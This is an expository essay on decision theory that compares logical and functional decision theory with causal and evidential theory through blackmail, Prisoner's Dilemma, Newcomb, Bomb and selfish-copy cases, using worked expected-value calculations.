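Blackmailers are less well informed about people and sometimes threaten the wrong ones. Suppose they threaten 1% of those who would refuse and 50% of those who would pay. They demand 10. If the victim refuses, they carry out the threat, which does 200 of harm to her and 600 to other people. The expected costs of the two policies are then:

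| Agent | Refusing | Paying | Policy under LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1% × 200 = 2 | 50% × 10 = 5 | Refuse |
| Counts others fully | 1% × 800 = 8 | 50% × 10 = 5 | Pay |

The selfish agent refuses because most of the harm falls on people she doesn't care about. An agent with an altruism weight of *w* expects a loss of 2 + 6*w* from refusing, so she refuses if her weight is below 0.5 and pays if it is above. The table leaves out the blackmailer's gain. If the impartial agent counted it, handing over the 10 would be no loss overall, and she would have even more reason to pay. Under CDT, both agents pay once a blackmailer has threatened them, because 10 is less than 200.

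So refusing is the more selfish policy in this example. If the agent is kind, a blackmailer who understands this may do better by threatening to harm bystanders than by threatening to harm only the agent.

But small changes can make the impartial agent refuse as well. If blackmailers wrongly threatened only 0.5% of refusers, the expected loss from refusing would be 4, less than the 5 from paying. She should also refuse if the blackmailer would use each payment to do more than 6 of further harm to other people, since paying would then have an expected loss above 50% × 16 = 8, the figure for refusing. And if the 10 would otherwise go to a famine charity and do 100 worth of good, the expected loss would be 50 from paying and 8 from refusing, so she would refuse for the sake of the people the charity feeds.

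### A dollar to avoid ruin

Many philosophers find it absurd to refuse once a threat has been made. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the referee Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting how people respond will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT tells you to refuse, he says, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. He objects that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it.

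Whether LDT recommends refusing depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would refuse. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 from everyone who would pay, and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance of being threatened anyway, so it is better only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million refusers. If the blackmailer threatens one refuser in a thousand, refusing costs $1,000 on average, so an LDT agent pays the dollar.

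This makes Schwarz's example less damaging, but it doesn't answer his objection. If the demand is $50,000 and the blackmailer is wrong about 1% of refusers, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $50,000. But an LDT agent among that 1% must lose $1,000,000 to save $50,000, which Schwarz would presumably find just as absurd.

Defenders of LDT reply that it is a mistake to hold the threat fixed and vary only the response. In discussing Parfit's hitchhiker, Arbital argues that no actual world exists in which the agent chose differently. The agent has to imagine such worlds to decide, and no fact requires her to imagine them the way causal decision theorists do. The victim of a threat may therefore reason that if her decision procedure's output were "pay", she would have been far more likely to be threatened.

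Arbital also argues that CDT agents work against themselves. Before Newcomb's predictor arrives, such an agent would pay $10 for someone to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. After the predictor had left, she would pay another $10 to send the gunman away. She would also pay for a binding commitment to resist blackmail, then pay to escape that commitment once a blackmailer had threatened her. An LDT agent can resist blackmail without such a commitment.

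Schwarz doesn't claim that this case refutes FDT, and he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Among people who already face a threat, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse face fewer threats, so the comparison depends on whom one counts. He also thinks an agent could be built to resist blackmail in another way, by giving her enough pride to prefer exposure to submission.

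### Cleverer blackmailers

Even people who accept the LDT reply can't yet prove that LDT agents resist blackmail in general. Arbital explains the difficulty with the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has a third option, "nuke", that costs both players $100.

Suppose a CDT player moves first, and an LDT player sees his move before making her own. She adopts the policy "defect if he cooperates, and nuke if he does anything else". He foresees this and cooperates, because cooperating gets him $0 and anything else loses him $100. She then defects and gets $3. Here the LDT agent is the blackmailer, and only her values could give her a reason to hold back.

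Now suppose the first player is more sophisticated. He works out which policy she will choose, and presses "nuke" unless she will cooperate unconditionally. Every other policy would cost her $100, while unconditional cooperation gets her $0, or $2 if he cooperates too. By the LDT formula, she should therefore surrender, which lets him defect and take the $3.

Arbital calls this the wrong answer and says a prudent agent should agree to trades that benefit both sides and ignore threats that would hurt both, or at least refuse often enough that blackmailers don't gain by making them. But the formula, as written, protects the agent only from blackmailers who give up when they predict a refusal. If a blackmailer will carry out the threat against anyone who refuses, refusing doesn't deter him, and surrendering has the higher expected utility.

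Arbital calls the missing result a "no-blackmail equilibrium". It would show that suitably rational agents neither give in to such threats nor gain by making them, but no one has derived it in a general way. Any solution would have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, which is difficult because a responder who demands $9 from a CDT proposer is also threatening to destroy money that both could have had.

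## Could better values do the work instead of a new theory?

Schwarz thinks an agent can cooperate and resist blackmail without a new theory of choice, if she has suitable values. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he keeps CDT and changes the agent's utility function.

He describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky confesses under CDT, and so does her clone. But if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she counts the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is then never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so she stays silent.

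With these prison sentences, a weaker concern for the clone is less reliable. Suppose a year of the clone's time matters half as much to Twinky as a year of her own. If the clone stays silent, the outcome is as bad for Twinky as serving 1.5 years herself if she stays silent, and 5 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, those figures are 10 and 7.5. Under CDT, she should stay silent only if she thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that the clone will. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes games of this kind, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. An LDT agent doesn't need to estimate what an exact copy will do, and she stays silent even if she cares nothing for the clone.

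Schwarz recommends pride as a defense against blackmail, but the pride has to be very strong. To refuse a demand for $1 when exposure would cost her $1,000,000, a victim must value her defiance at more than $999,999. She would then also refuse a blackmailer who picked victims at random, even though an LDT agent would pay him.

For a world like ours, Schwarz proposes building "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others". He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's recommendations correct.

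### How evolution could produce such values

If cooperation has been useful throughout our history, we might expect evolution to have favored people who make choices that CDT calls irrational, but it could instead have favored people who care about each other. Schwarz credits this idea to others, especially Skyrms in *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn in chapter 6 of *Ruling Passions*.

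Skyrms's work explains when cooperation can spread. His lecture uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is the dollar version with one added to each number. Suppose the payoffs are numbers of offspring, and each animal inherits a tendency to cooperate or defect. With probability *e* it meets its own type, and otherwise it meets an animal picked at random. An animal that cooperates has one fewer offspring, and its partner has two more. A cooperator's chance of having a cooperating partner is higher than a defector's by *e*, so on average it gains 2*e* more offspring from its partner than a defector does. This outweighs the one offspring it gives up when *e* is above 0.5.

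In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms argues that the right framework for such encounters comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT. To calculate a trait's expected success, we use the probability of meeting each kind of partner, given the trait. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, Skyrms applies the method to relatives, who tend to share traits. Biologists call a similar condition Hamilton's rule, under which an act of help can spread if the recipient's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two animals are related, exceeds the helper's loss.

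None of this requires the animals to use EDT or LDT. A parent who loves her children will help them under CDT too, and evolution may have given her that love because helping relatives spreads the genes that produce it.

### Gauthier's route

David Gauthier did the reverse in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that people take no interest in one another's interests, and changed the rule by which they choose. A "straightforward maximizer" does whatever is best for her on each occasion. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by defecting. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person should become a constrained maximizer, because other people can partly tell which kind she is. He also thought it rational for her to act on this disposition once she has it, which Parfit denied.

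Whether the change pays depends on how well people recognize each other. Suppose a share *r* of the population is constrained. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate with probability *x*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer manages to exploit a constrained one with probability *y*, and otherwise both defect. In the dollar version, their average payoffs are:

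- Constrained maximizer: 1 + *rx* − (1 − *r*)*y*
- Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2*ry*

The constrained maximizer does better when *x*/*y* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the share of the population that is constrained, *x* is how often constrained maximizers recognize each other, and *y* is how often the others exploit them. If half the population is constrained, *x* must be more than three times *y*.

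Schwarz complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned Gauthier, or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", although FDT closely resembles both. Like Gauthier's theory, LDT leaves an agent's selfish values unchanged. In Levinstein and Soares's example, an FDT agent cooperates with her twin because this brings about "a better outcome for me". Unlike Gauthier's agent, she doesn't have to acquire a disposition first.

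### Trading altruism against correlation

In the dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can calculate how much altruism has the same effect as a given amount of shared reasoning. Let *a* be the player's altruism weight, and let *p* be the probability that the two players' moves come from the same reasoning; otherwise, their moves are independent.

Cooperating costs her $1 and gives him $2, whatever he does, which is worth 2*a* − 1 to her. If he reasons as she does, her cooperating also goes with his. That gives her $2 and costs him $1, which is worth 2 − *a* to her. Under LDT, she should therefore cooperate when

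2*a* − 1 + *p*(2 − *a*) > 0

which, for any weight below 2, simplifies to

*p* > (1 − 2*a*) / (2 − *a*)

A CDT agent takes the other player's move as given whether or not they reason alike, so she ignores *p* and cooperates only when *a* is above 0.5.

| Altruism weight | LDT agent cooperates when *p* is | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (spiteful) | Above 1, which is impossible | Defects |
| 0 (selfish) | Above 0.5 | Defects |
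| 0.25 | Above about 0.29 | Defects |
| 0.5 | Above 0 | Is indifferent |

The selfish agent's threshold of 0.5 agrees with the 75% match rate calculated earlier. If the other player reasons as she does half the time, and matches her choice by chance in half of the remaining cases, their choices match 75% of the time. The spiteful agent loses a dollar of utility for every dollar the other player gains, so she has nothing to gain from cooperating, even with an exact copy of herself.

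The first inequality can also be written 2*a* + 2*p* − *ap* > 1, which stays the same if we swap *a* and *p*. A selfish LDT agent who is 60% sure that the other player shares her reasoning therefore makes the same choice as a CDT agent with an altruism weight of 0.6. This also holds for other stakes. If cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, the LDT agent cooperates when

*b*(*a* + *p*) > *c*(1 + *ap*)

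If cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $10, a CDT agent will cooperate as long as it gives the other player's payoff a weight above 0.1 relative to its own. A selfish LDT agent will cooperate as long as it puts the probability that the two players' decisions are linked above 0.1. An observer who saw only choices like these could not tell whether the player cared about the other player or was selfish and followed LDT.

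### Cases that separate them

Better values can replace a new theory only when the agent's choice affects someone she might care about. In Newcomb's problem, nobody else gains if she leaves the $1,000. A CDT agent who planned to give her winnings to charity would take both boxes for the charity's sake. Schwarz accepts this result because he thinks she should take both boxes and that such situations almost never arise.

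A reader of Schwarz's post suggested a more ordinary example, which Schwarz restated. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she hadn't worked out that, under FDT, he would return the $9. Under FDT, Fred compares the $11 he would have left with the $10 she would otherwise have paid, and returns the $9. Under CDT, he keeps it. Altruism is no substitute for FDT here, because the $9 only moves from one person to the other. A CDT agent has no reason to give it back unless he cares more about Alice than about himself, or values something besides the money.

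The two kinds of agent also differ when the other person's choice isn't linked to theirs. A CDT agent with a weight of 0.6 cooperates in the dollar version even with someone who is certain to defect. A selfish LDT agent defects against that person, and also against a program that always cooperates. She would also take a safe chance to gain $5 by making a stranger lose $100, while a CDT agent with a weight above 0.05 would not.

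Schwarz worked out the hardest case for his proposal himself, in reply to a reader's question about autopilots. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote. They have the same data and aims, and they all know this. Very rarely, cosmic rays disturb one of them, and it is then safer to divert to the nearest airport.

Suppose each pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of being disturbed, and a disturbed pilot votes the opposite way from the others. Diverting without need wastes $50,000, while flying on with a disturbed pilot does an extra $10 million of harm on average. A sound pilot who follows CDT reasons that her vote matters only if the other two disagree, which happens only if one of them is disturbed. Voting to divert therefore saves $20 on average and costs nothing. All three reason this way, so they divert nearly every flight and waste $50,000 each time. An LDT pilot compares the result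 of all the sound pilots voting to continue, which costs $30 on average, with the result of them all voting to divert, so she votes to continue.

The pilots can't solve this by caring more about each other, because they already want the same thing. Schwarz calls the result perplexing "at first glance" and notes that the problem resembles Newcomb's and would be relatively easy to set up. He suggests a better design, in which each pilot votes as if the others weren't there and the plane diverts whenever they disagree. But he acknowledges a better design doesn't settle what a pilot should do in a badly designed plane.

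Each pilot could also treat her own vote as evidence about the others' votes, without any change to the pilots' values or the plane. EDT recommends this, and so does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for artificial agents that learn alongside one another. Its agents are uncertain about their own policies as well as their surroundings, and they predict an act's consequences by conditioning on the act. They can therefore take account of similar agents without LDT's logical counterfactuals. But the framework is a form of EDT, so defenders of LDT could ask how its agents would handle the cat example, in which the cat's admirers are more often infected.

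### Are the values an answer or a different question?

Some of LDT's defenders object that Schwarz has changed the problem. The original Twinky doesn't care about her clone, so telling her what she should do if she cared doesn't help her. One commenter, whom Schwarz addresses as James, compares decision puzzles to the small tests that programmers run on their code. The puzzle specifies what counts as a good result, and a decision theory passes if it finds the strategy that scores best. Changing the agent's goals to rescue a failing theory would erase the distinction between goals and strategies.

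Schwarz replies that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. He also points out that CDT and EDT have precise formulations, while FDT is still a sketch.

Schwarz uses altruism to explain how agents who follow CDT could do well, so that LDT's defenders can't treat the success of cooperators as support for their theory. James's objection would be decisive if Schwarz were instead using altruism to show what a selfish person should do, but Schwarz thinks the selfish Twinky should confess.

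But Schwarz needs different values for different problems. Twinky has to be kind, and the blackmailer's victim has to be proud. Kindness alone can make blackmail easier when the threat is to harm other people. Arbital instead presents refusing blackmail as a result of one general way of evaluating decisions, and calls this "simply rational" rather than "usefully irrational". Needing only one rule is an advantage if the rule is right. Schwarz could answer that real people already have many values, so nobody has to add them. In the comments under *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on simple utility functions, and says that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers.

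### The few who defect

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) counts his puzzle about a few CDT agents hidden among many LDT agents as an open problem. The puzzle challenges the claim that LDT agents do better. If all the agents are selfish and a share *s* of them follow LDT and cooperate, each LDT agent averages 2*s* dollars and each CDT agent averages 1 + 2*s*, which is always a dollar more. When fewer than half follow LDT, the LDT agents do better by defecting too, and everyone gets $1.

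| Share who follow LDT | LDT agents average | CDT agents average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.00 | – |
| 90% | $1.80 | $2.80 |
| 60% | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| 40% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0% | – | $1.00 |

A population that follows only LDT does better than one that follows only CDT. But in a mixed population, a CDT agent has no reason to want to become an LDT agent. Dai finds this puzzling because one argument for LDT was that agents who follow other theories would want to become more like LDT agents.

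The same difficulty is worse for the agents Schwarz would build. Suppose CDT agents with an altruism weight above 0.5 mix with selfish ones. The kind agents cooperate with everyone, however few of them there are. If they make up 40% of the population, they average $0.80 and the selfish agents average $1.80. LDT agents in their place would have stopped cooperating and received $1. The kind agents may not regret this, because they value the money that others receive. But they make more money in a population like this only if they can find each other, as in Skyrms's model.

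The exchange about whether LDT agents in effect care about one another began as an attempt to explain this result. A commenter asked Dai to imagine two groups that can each coordinate their members' choices and care only about their own average. Members of the larger group mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate, while the smaller group tells its members to defect. On this account, the larger group does worse because it cares about more people, and the difference in decision theory is irrelevant.

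Dai objected that the situation isn't symmetrical. If a few LDT agents live among many CDT agents, the LDT agents gain nothing from being few, because the CDT agents defect anyway. The commenter replied that it would be symmetrical if both groups could coordinate. Another commenter suggested putting 99% of a population of LDT agents in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason separately from the rest and defect. They would then have the same advantage as the CDT agents, like LDT agents wearing a "CDT sticker". But this commenter added that agents who learned their room's color only later should probably ignore it and cooperate.

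The commenter found caring hard to tell apart from clever cooperation because *a* and *p* can be swapped, so either one leads to the same choices in these games. They can be told apart in Dai's example, where one agent alone decides whether to attack another, because a selfish agent may have nothing to gain from holding back.

Other commenters thought the mixed population was not a serious problem for LDT. One compared it to knowing that you can get away with cheating while everyone else thinks they can't. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argued that no theory can be best in every environment. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver following any sensible theory will swerve to avoid a rock, which never swerves, so the rock comes out ahead. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory,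 so it doesn't raise the same puzzle.

### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" dilemma. They call a dilemma fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that dilemma. Schwarz answers that whether FDT agents do better depends on the environment, the measure of success and what the agents care about.

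In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, LDT agents end up much richer on average than CDT agents. But among agents who see that both boxes are full, the CDT agents leave with $1,000 more. Only the first comparison includes the effect of an agent's policy on which situations she gets into.

Schwarz thinks the second is somewhat closer to a proper test of a decision theory. He would compare results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, but admits he can't prove this test is better. A commenter replied that a CDT agent could never see the million with a perfect predictor and would rarely see it with an imperfect one. An agent wondering how to live would surely want to know how often each situation comes up, though one already looking at two full boxes may not care.

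The word "fair" doesn't settle the matter either. Schwarz notes that causal theorists regard Newcomb's problem as unfair because the result depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't control. Evidential theorists would say that a problem is fair only if the outcome depends on the agent's act in the evidential sense, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding*, Schwarz adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon offers the usual two boxes, but puts the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so people who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000 and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz regards the demon as no less fair than Newcomb's predictor, since each rewards one disposition.

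If both predictors are perfect and an agent will meet exactly one of them, one-boxing in the original problem is the better policy only when the chance of meeting the original predictor is above about 50.03%. An updateless agent who considered both predictors from the start would choose by this calculation, so the case refutes only the claim that one-boxers always do better. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that situations like the original are far more common in life. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, but they seldom reward her for being untrustworthy elsewhere.

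If the demon punished FDT agents for their theory and not for their choices, no agent could protect herself by choosing differently. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill also separates the question of what kind of agent it is best to be from the question of which choice is rational. He allows that it may sometimes be best to be an agent who follows FDT, even if FDT is wrong about what is rational.

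Two preprints from 2026 show how much the ranking of decision theories depends on the chosen test. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* measures a theory by the average utility of agents who follow it. By this measure, CDT does better than EDT if the agents' models of the world are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second condition would fail if, for example, following CDT made people unhappily introspective. It also fails if a predictor fills boxes according to the theory an agent follows, so the result doesn't apply to the cases that matter most to LDT's defenders.

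*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) proposes judging decision theories by problems that could actually occur, and defends CDT with a series of four such problems. In the first, a lesion makes people want to smoke and harms their health, and nearly everyone accepts CDT's answer that they may as well smoke. In the second, the lesion affects their decision rule instead of their desires. The last is Newcomb's problem. Anyone who rejects CDT's answer to the last problem has to say where in the series CDT first goes wrong. The paper argues that FDT should give the same answer as CDT to the second problem, since it doesn't matter to a smoker what others with the same rule do. A defender of LDT could then say that CDT goes wrong once a predictor works out what the agent's procedure will output.

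### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to have worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. A CDT agent takes his own existence as given, has no children and is happy.

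The recommendation depends on the numbers. Let a happy life be worth *h*, a miserable life *m* and never existing 0. Let *g* be the probability that the father's choice came from the same procedure, and suppose the son would have been born anyway if it didn't. Having children is then worth *m*, and not having them is worth (1 − *g*)*h*, so an LDT agent has children when

*g* > 1 − *m*/*h*

If a miserable life is worth 60 and a happy one 100, he has children when *g* is above 0.4. If a miserable life is worth only 10, *g* must be above 0.9.

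James replied that the father can't have faced the same choice. The argument gives the son a reason to have children, but not the father, unless the father's existence also depended on that choice. Going back through the generations doesn't help, because the first ancestor would have had no such reason and so would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to *believe* that his father faced the same choice.

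Another reply is that the two sons being compared face different choices. The son who follows CDT chooses between a happy and a miserable life, while the son who follows FDT chooses between a miserable life and a serious risk of never being born. Heighn, a defender of FDT, suggested a version in which each father followed the same theory as his son. In that version, sons who follow FDT live miserably, and sons who follow CDT are never born.

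A critic of FDT replies in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that if the world gives rational people worse payouts, being rational won't always leave them better off. This defends CDT against critics who try to refute it just by showing that its followers do worse. By the same reasoning, the misery of FDT agents in Schwarz's version can't refute FDT.

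The son's values matter as much as his theory. If he thought a miserable life was no better than never existing, *m* would be zero or less, and he would remain childless under both LDT and CDT, however high *g* was.

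## Can a purely selfish agent follow the theory at all?

In most of the examples so far, it was clear whose money or life a selfish agent cared about. But if she has exact copies, or might be a predictor's simulation, the word "me" may no longer refer to anyone in the LDT formula. Wei Dai thinks one common kind of selfishness doesn't fit UDT, his version of the theory, at all.

### A map without a "you are here" arrow

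UDT's utility function ranks histories. A history describes everything that happens in a world from beginning to end, but it doesn't mark any person in that world as "me". A centered history adds that mark, like a "you are here" arrow on a map.

Suppose an experimenter makes an exact copy of Anna while she sleeps and wakes the two Annas in identical rooms. In one history, the Anna in room 1 gets $100 and the Anna in room 2 gets nothing. To a selfish Anna, this history is worth 100 if the pointer is on room 1 and 0 if the pointer is on room 2. Without a pointer marking which Anna she is, the history has no definite value to her, but the LDT formula requires a single number for each outcome.

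Values that depend on the pointer are indexical, which means they refer to "me", "here" or "now". *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, the same belief gives them opposing aims. Similarly, both Annas think "I want the money", but each wants it to go to her own room.

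Agents with different aims can still make the same choice. Suppose each Anna wants the money for herself, and can either take $1 or have $2 sent to the other. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy, each gets $2 if their shared procedure outputs "give" and $1 if it outputs "take", so each prefers "give" for her own sake.

They no longer agree if only one of them gets the choice, a case discussed in the comments on Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* Before the copying, Anna might expect to become either person with equal probability. A policy of taking is worth ½ × $1 = $0.50 to her, and a policy of giving ½ × $2 = $1. But once she knows she is the one choosing, she gets $1 by taking and nothing by giving. A selfish Anna who foresees this would want to turn herself into someone who gives. Her values are not "reflectively consistent", because she would choose to replace them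 if she could.

UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function has no pointer. Dai thinks the theory implicitly assumes that agents have no indexical values. He put this assumption first in his 2023 list of open problems because people do seem to have such values. He has also said that UDT essentially forces an agent to be altruistic towards her copies, though elsewhere he says she needn't value them equally. Her utility function could give the Anna in room 1 twice the weight of the Anna in room 2, but both Annas would have to use those weights and keep them whatever they observed.

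### Three designs for a selfish agent

In his earlier post, Dai asks how someone could design a selfish agent, hoping that this would help explain selfish people. He considers three designs:

- The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, such as its own pleasure.
- The agent's utility function contains a detailed and permanent description of the agent.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, but after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

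Only the agent with the permanent description is reflectively consistent. Dai tests the designs with a puzzle called the Counterfactual Mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, an agent that cares only about its own perceptions expects only a loss from paying, and an agent whose concern narrows with each observation no longer cares about the version of itself that saw heads. Both refuse to pay, though before the toss both would have wanted to change themselves into agents that pay.

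But people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter replied that a brain needs only a way to point at its owner, much as the same memory address refers to different data on different computers. This could explain how people become selfish, but two copies would point at different people, so they would be in the same position as the Annas.

Dai sees several options for a person whose values have narrowed. She could freeze her values as they are now, or decide that the narrowing was a mistake and restore earlier ones. If she restores the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. She could also keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she doesn't want one that feels alien. Dai doesn't choose between these options, and concludes that "selfishness may offer just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism".

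### The Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case of this kind. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she tells you that she predicted Right. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

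Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100 and take Right, but under FDT you should take Left. If your procedure outputs "Left" in response to the bomb, it almost certainly did so in the simulation too, in which case the predictor put no bomb in the box and you save $100. Let *D* be the number of dollars that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average, and a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100, so Left is better unless *D* is above 10²⁶. If *D* is a billion, the average cost of taking Left is a millionth of a billionth of a dollar.

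MacAskill finds this recommendation much more implausible than even the worst ones from CDT or EDT. It violates his Guaranteed Payoffs principle, under which someone who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the one that brings her the most. Defenders of FDT can reply, as they do for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb.

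Dai thinks the case is a good objection to UDT as a theory for people, but only if the simulated person also saw a bomb. Suppose instead that the simulated person saw an empty Left box and took it because it was free. The real person then sees a bomb only if the predictor made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. In that rare event, taking Right costs $100, while taking Left loses *D*. UDT therefore recommends Right, and there is no dispute.

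If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about the person now looking at the bomb should then take Right, however likely she is to be the simulation. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100. UDT recommends Left because its utility function counts what happens to the real person, whichever of the two is choosing.

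This reasoning assumes that the simulated woman is conscious and can wonder whether she is real. One commenter suggested that the predictor might not need to simulate anyone, but added that any accurate enough model of a conscious person might itself be conscious. If the woman is sure she is real, she has the same selfish reason to take Right.

### A simulation that cares about the real agent

The same uncertainty can lead even a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) discuss in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

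0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This reasoning differs from LDT because she thinks her act influences either the prediction or the real choice, but never both.

But the calculation uses the same utility function for both the simulation and the real agent. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from money in a box that someone else will open. The first term would disappear, leaving −$500, so she would take both boxes.

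Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach works for many other problems. If the agent has suitable beliefs about which instance of herself she might be, the policy that looked best in advance is among those that CDT allows. Their method requires the behavior of predictors and copies to vary continuously with the agent's policy. All their problems give the agent a single utility function over final results, so their proof doesn't cover an agent with indexical values.

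### Values or decision theory?

One commenter thought the dispute about Bomb was about values. On this view, people who accept FDT's answer value all their copies equally, while people who accept CDT's answer value only the version they find themselves to be. The argument over which answer is rational would then be mostly about words. Dai thought this was a fair point about why UDT seems counterintuitive to many people, but he didn't think the dispute was only verbal. He argued that a CDT agent who could modify herself would have a reason to give up both CDT and her indexical values.

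Another participant objected that a decision theory has no values of its own, and that an FDT agent can cooperate with a twin she doesn't care about. The commenter replied that the claim was only about cases like Bomb, in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit the others. The cases differ because both twins gain when they cooperate, while someone who takes Left and finds a real bomb gains nothing.

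### Could she adopt UDT anyway?

In reply to Dai's comment on Bomb, a reader pointed out that before opening her eyes, even an indexically selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said that if she hadn't bound herself, she could still argue that taking Right was rational given her values. He didn't know how to answer her unless someone could show that those values were wrong. The reader agreed that taking Right would be rational for her.

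The reader then proposed that she adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only people who saw the bomb without having bound themselves. This function needs no pointer, and the reader thought UDT would then recommend Right. UDT would do so only if she also started from her beliefs after seeing the bomb, because Left is still the better policy under her earlier beliefs.

Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but said that she would no longer be indexically selfish, because she would now care about whoever fits a certain description instead of about herself. Dai called this a different and perhaps alien way of being selfish. She might want to think for a long time before committing to it, and UDT would not fit her values in the meantime. Without futuristic technology, she probably couldn't make the commitment binding anyway.

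The reader also suggested, more generally, adding up her utility over everyone who might be "me". If *u*(*h*, *i*) is the value of the history *h* to her when the pointer is on person *i*, her new utility function is

U(*h*) = Σ *u*(*h*, *i*)

where the sum covers all the people she might be. If only one of the two Annas has a choice, taking is worth 1 + 0 = 1 and giving is worth 0 + 2 = 2. The new function therefore recommends giving, as Anna would have wanted before the copying. In Bomb, the simulation gains and loses nothing, so the total depends only on the real person, and UDT recommends Left.

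Dai's objection to the narrower proposal applies here too. If Anna uses the sum, she gives up $1 so that someone else can have $2, as she would if she cared about both people equally. The reader claimed only that a selfish agent would want to adopt the sum in many simple worlds. In more complicated worlds, two agents may be unable to tell themselves apart in their utility functions and still choose differently.

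Dai considers this a problem for a theory of human choice. He is less worried about AI because he sees no good reason to give an AI values of this kind.

### A ticket that pays on tails

Copies also make it hard to say what a selfish person should pay for a bet. Armstrong developed anthropic decision theory, a version of UDT, for problems about copies and about an agent's own existence. In one of these problems, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two people on tails, each in an identical closed room. Each person must decide how much she would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails.

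Philosophers usually start by asking how confident she should be that the coin landed tails. "Halfers" say 1/2, because someone would be in her position either way. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three people who might be in her position exist only if it landed tails. Armstrong avoids this dispute by using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and asking which policy is best, given what the people value.

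Suppose everyone buys at a price of *x* dollars. On heads, one person loses *x*, and on tails, two people each gain 1 − *x*. For people who value the total gain, buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

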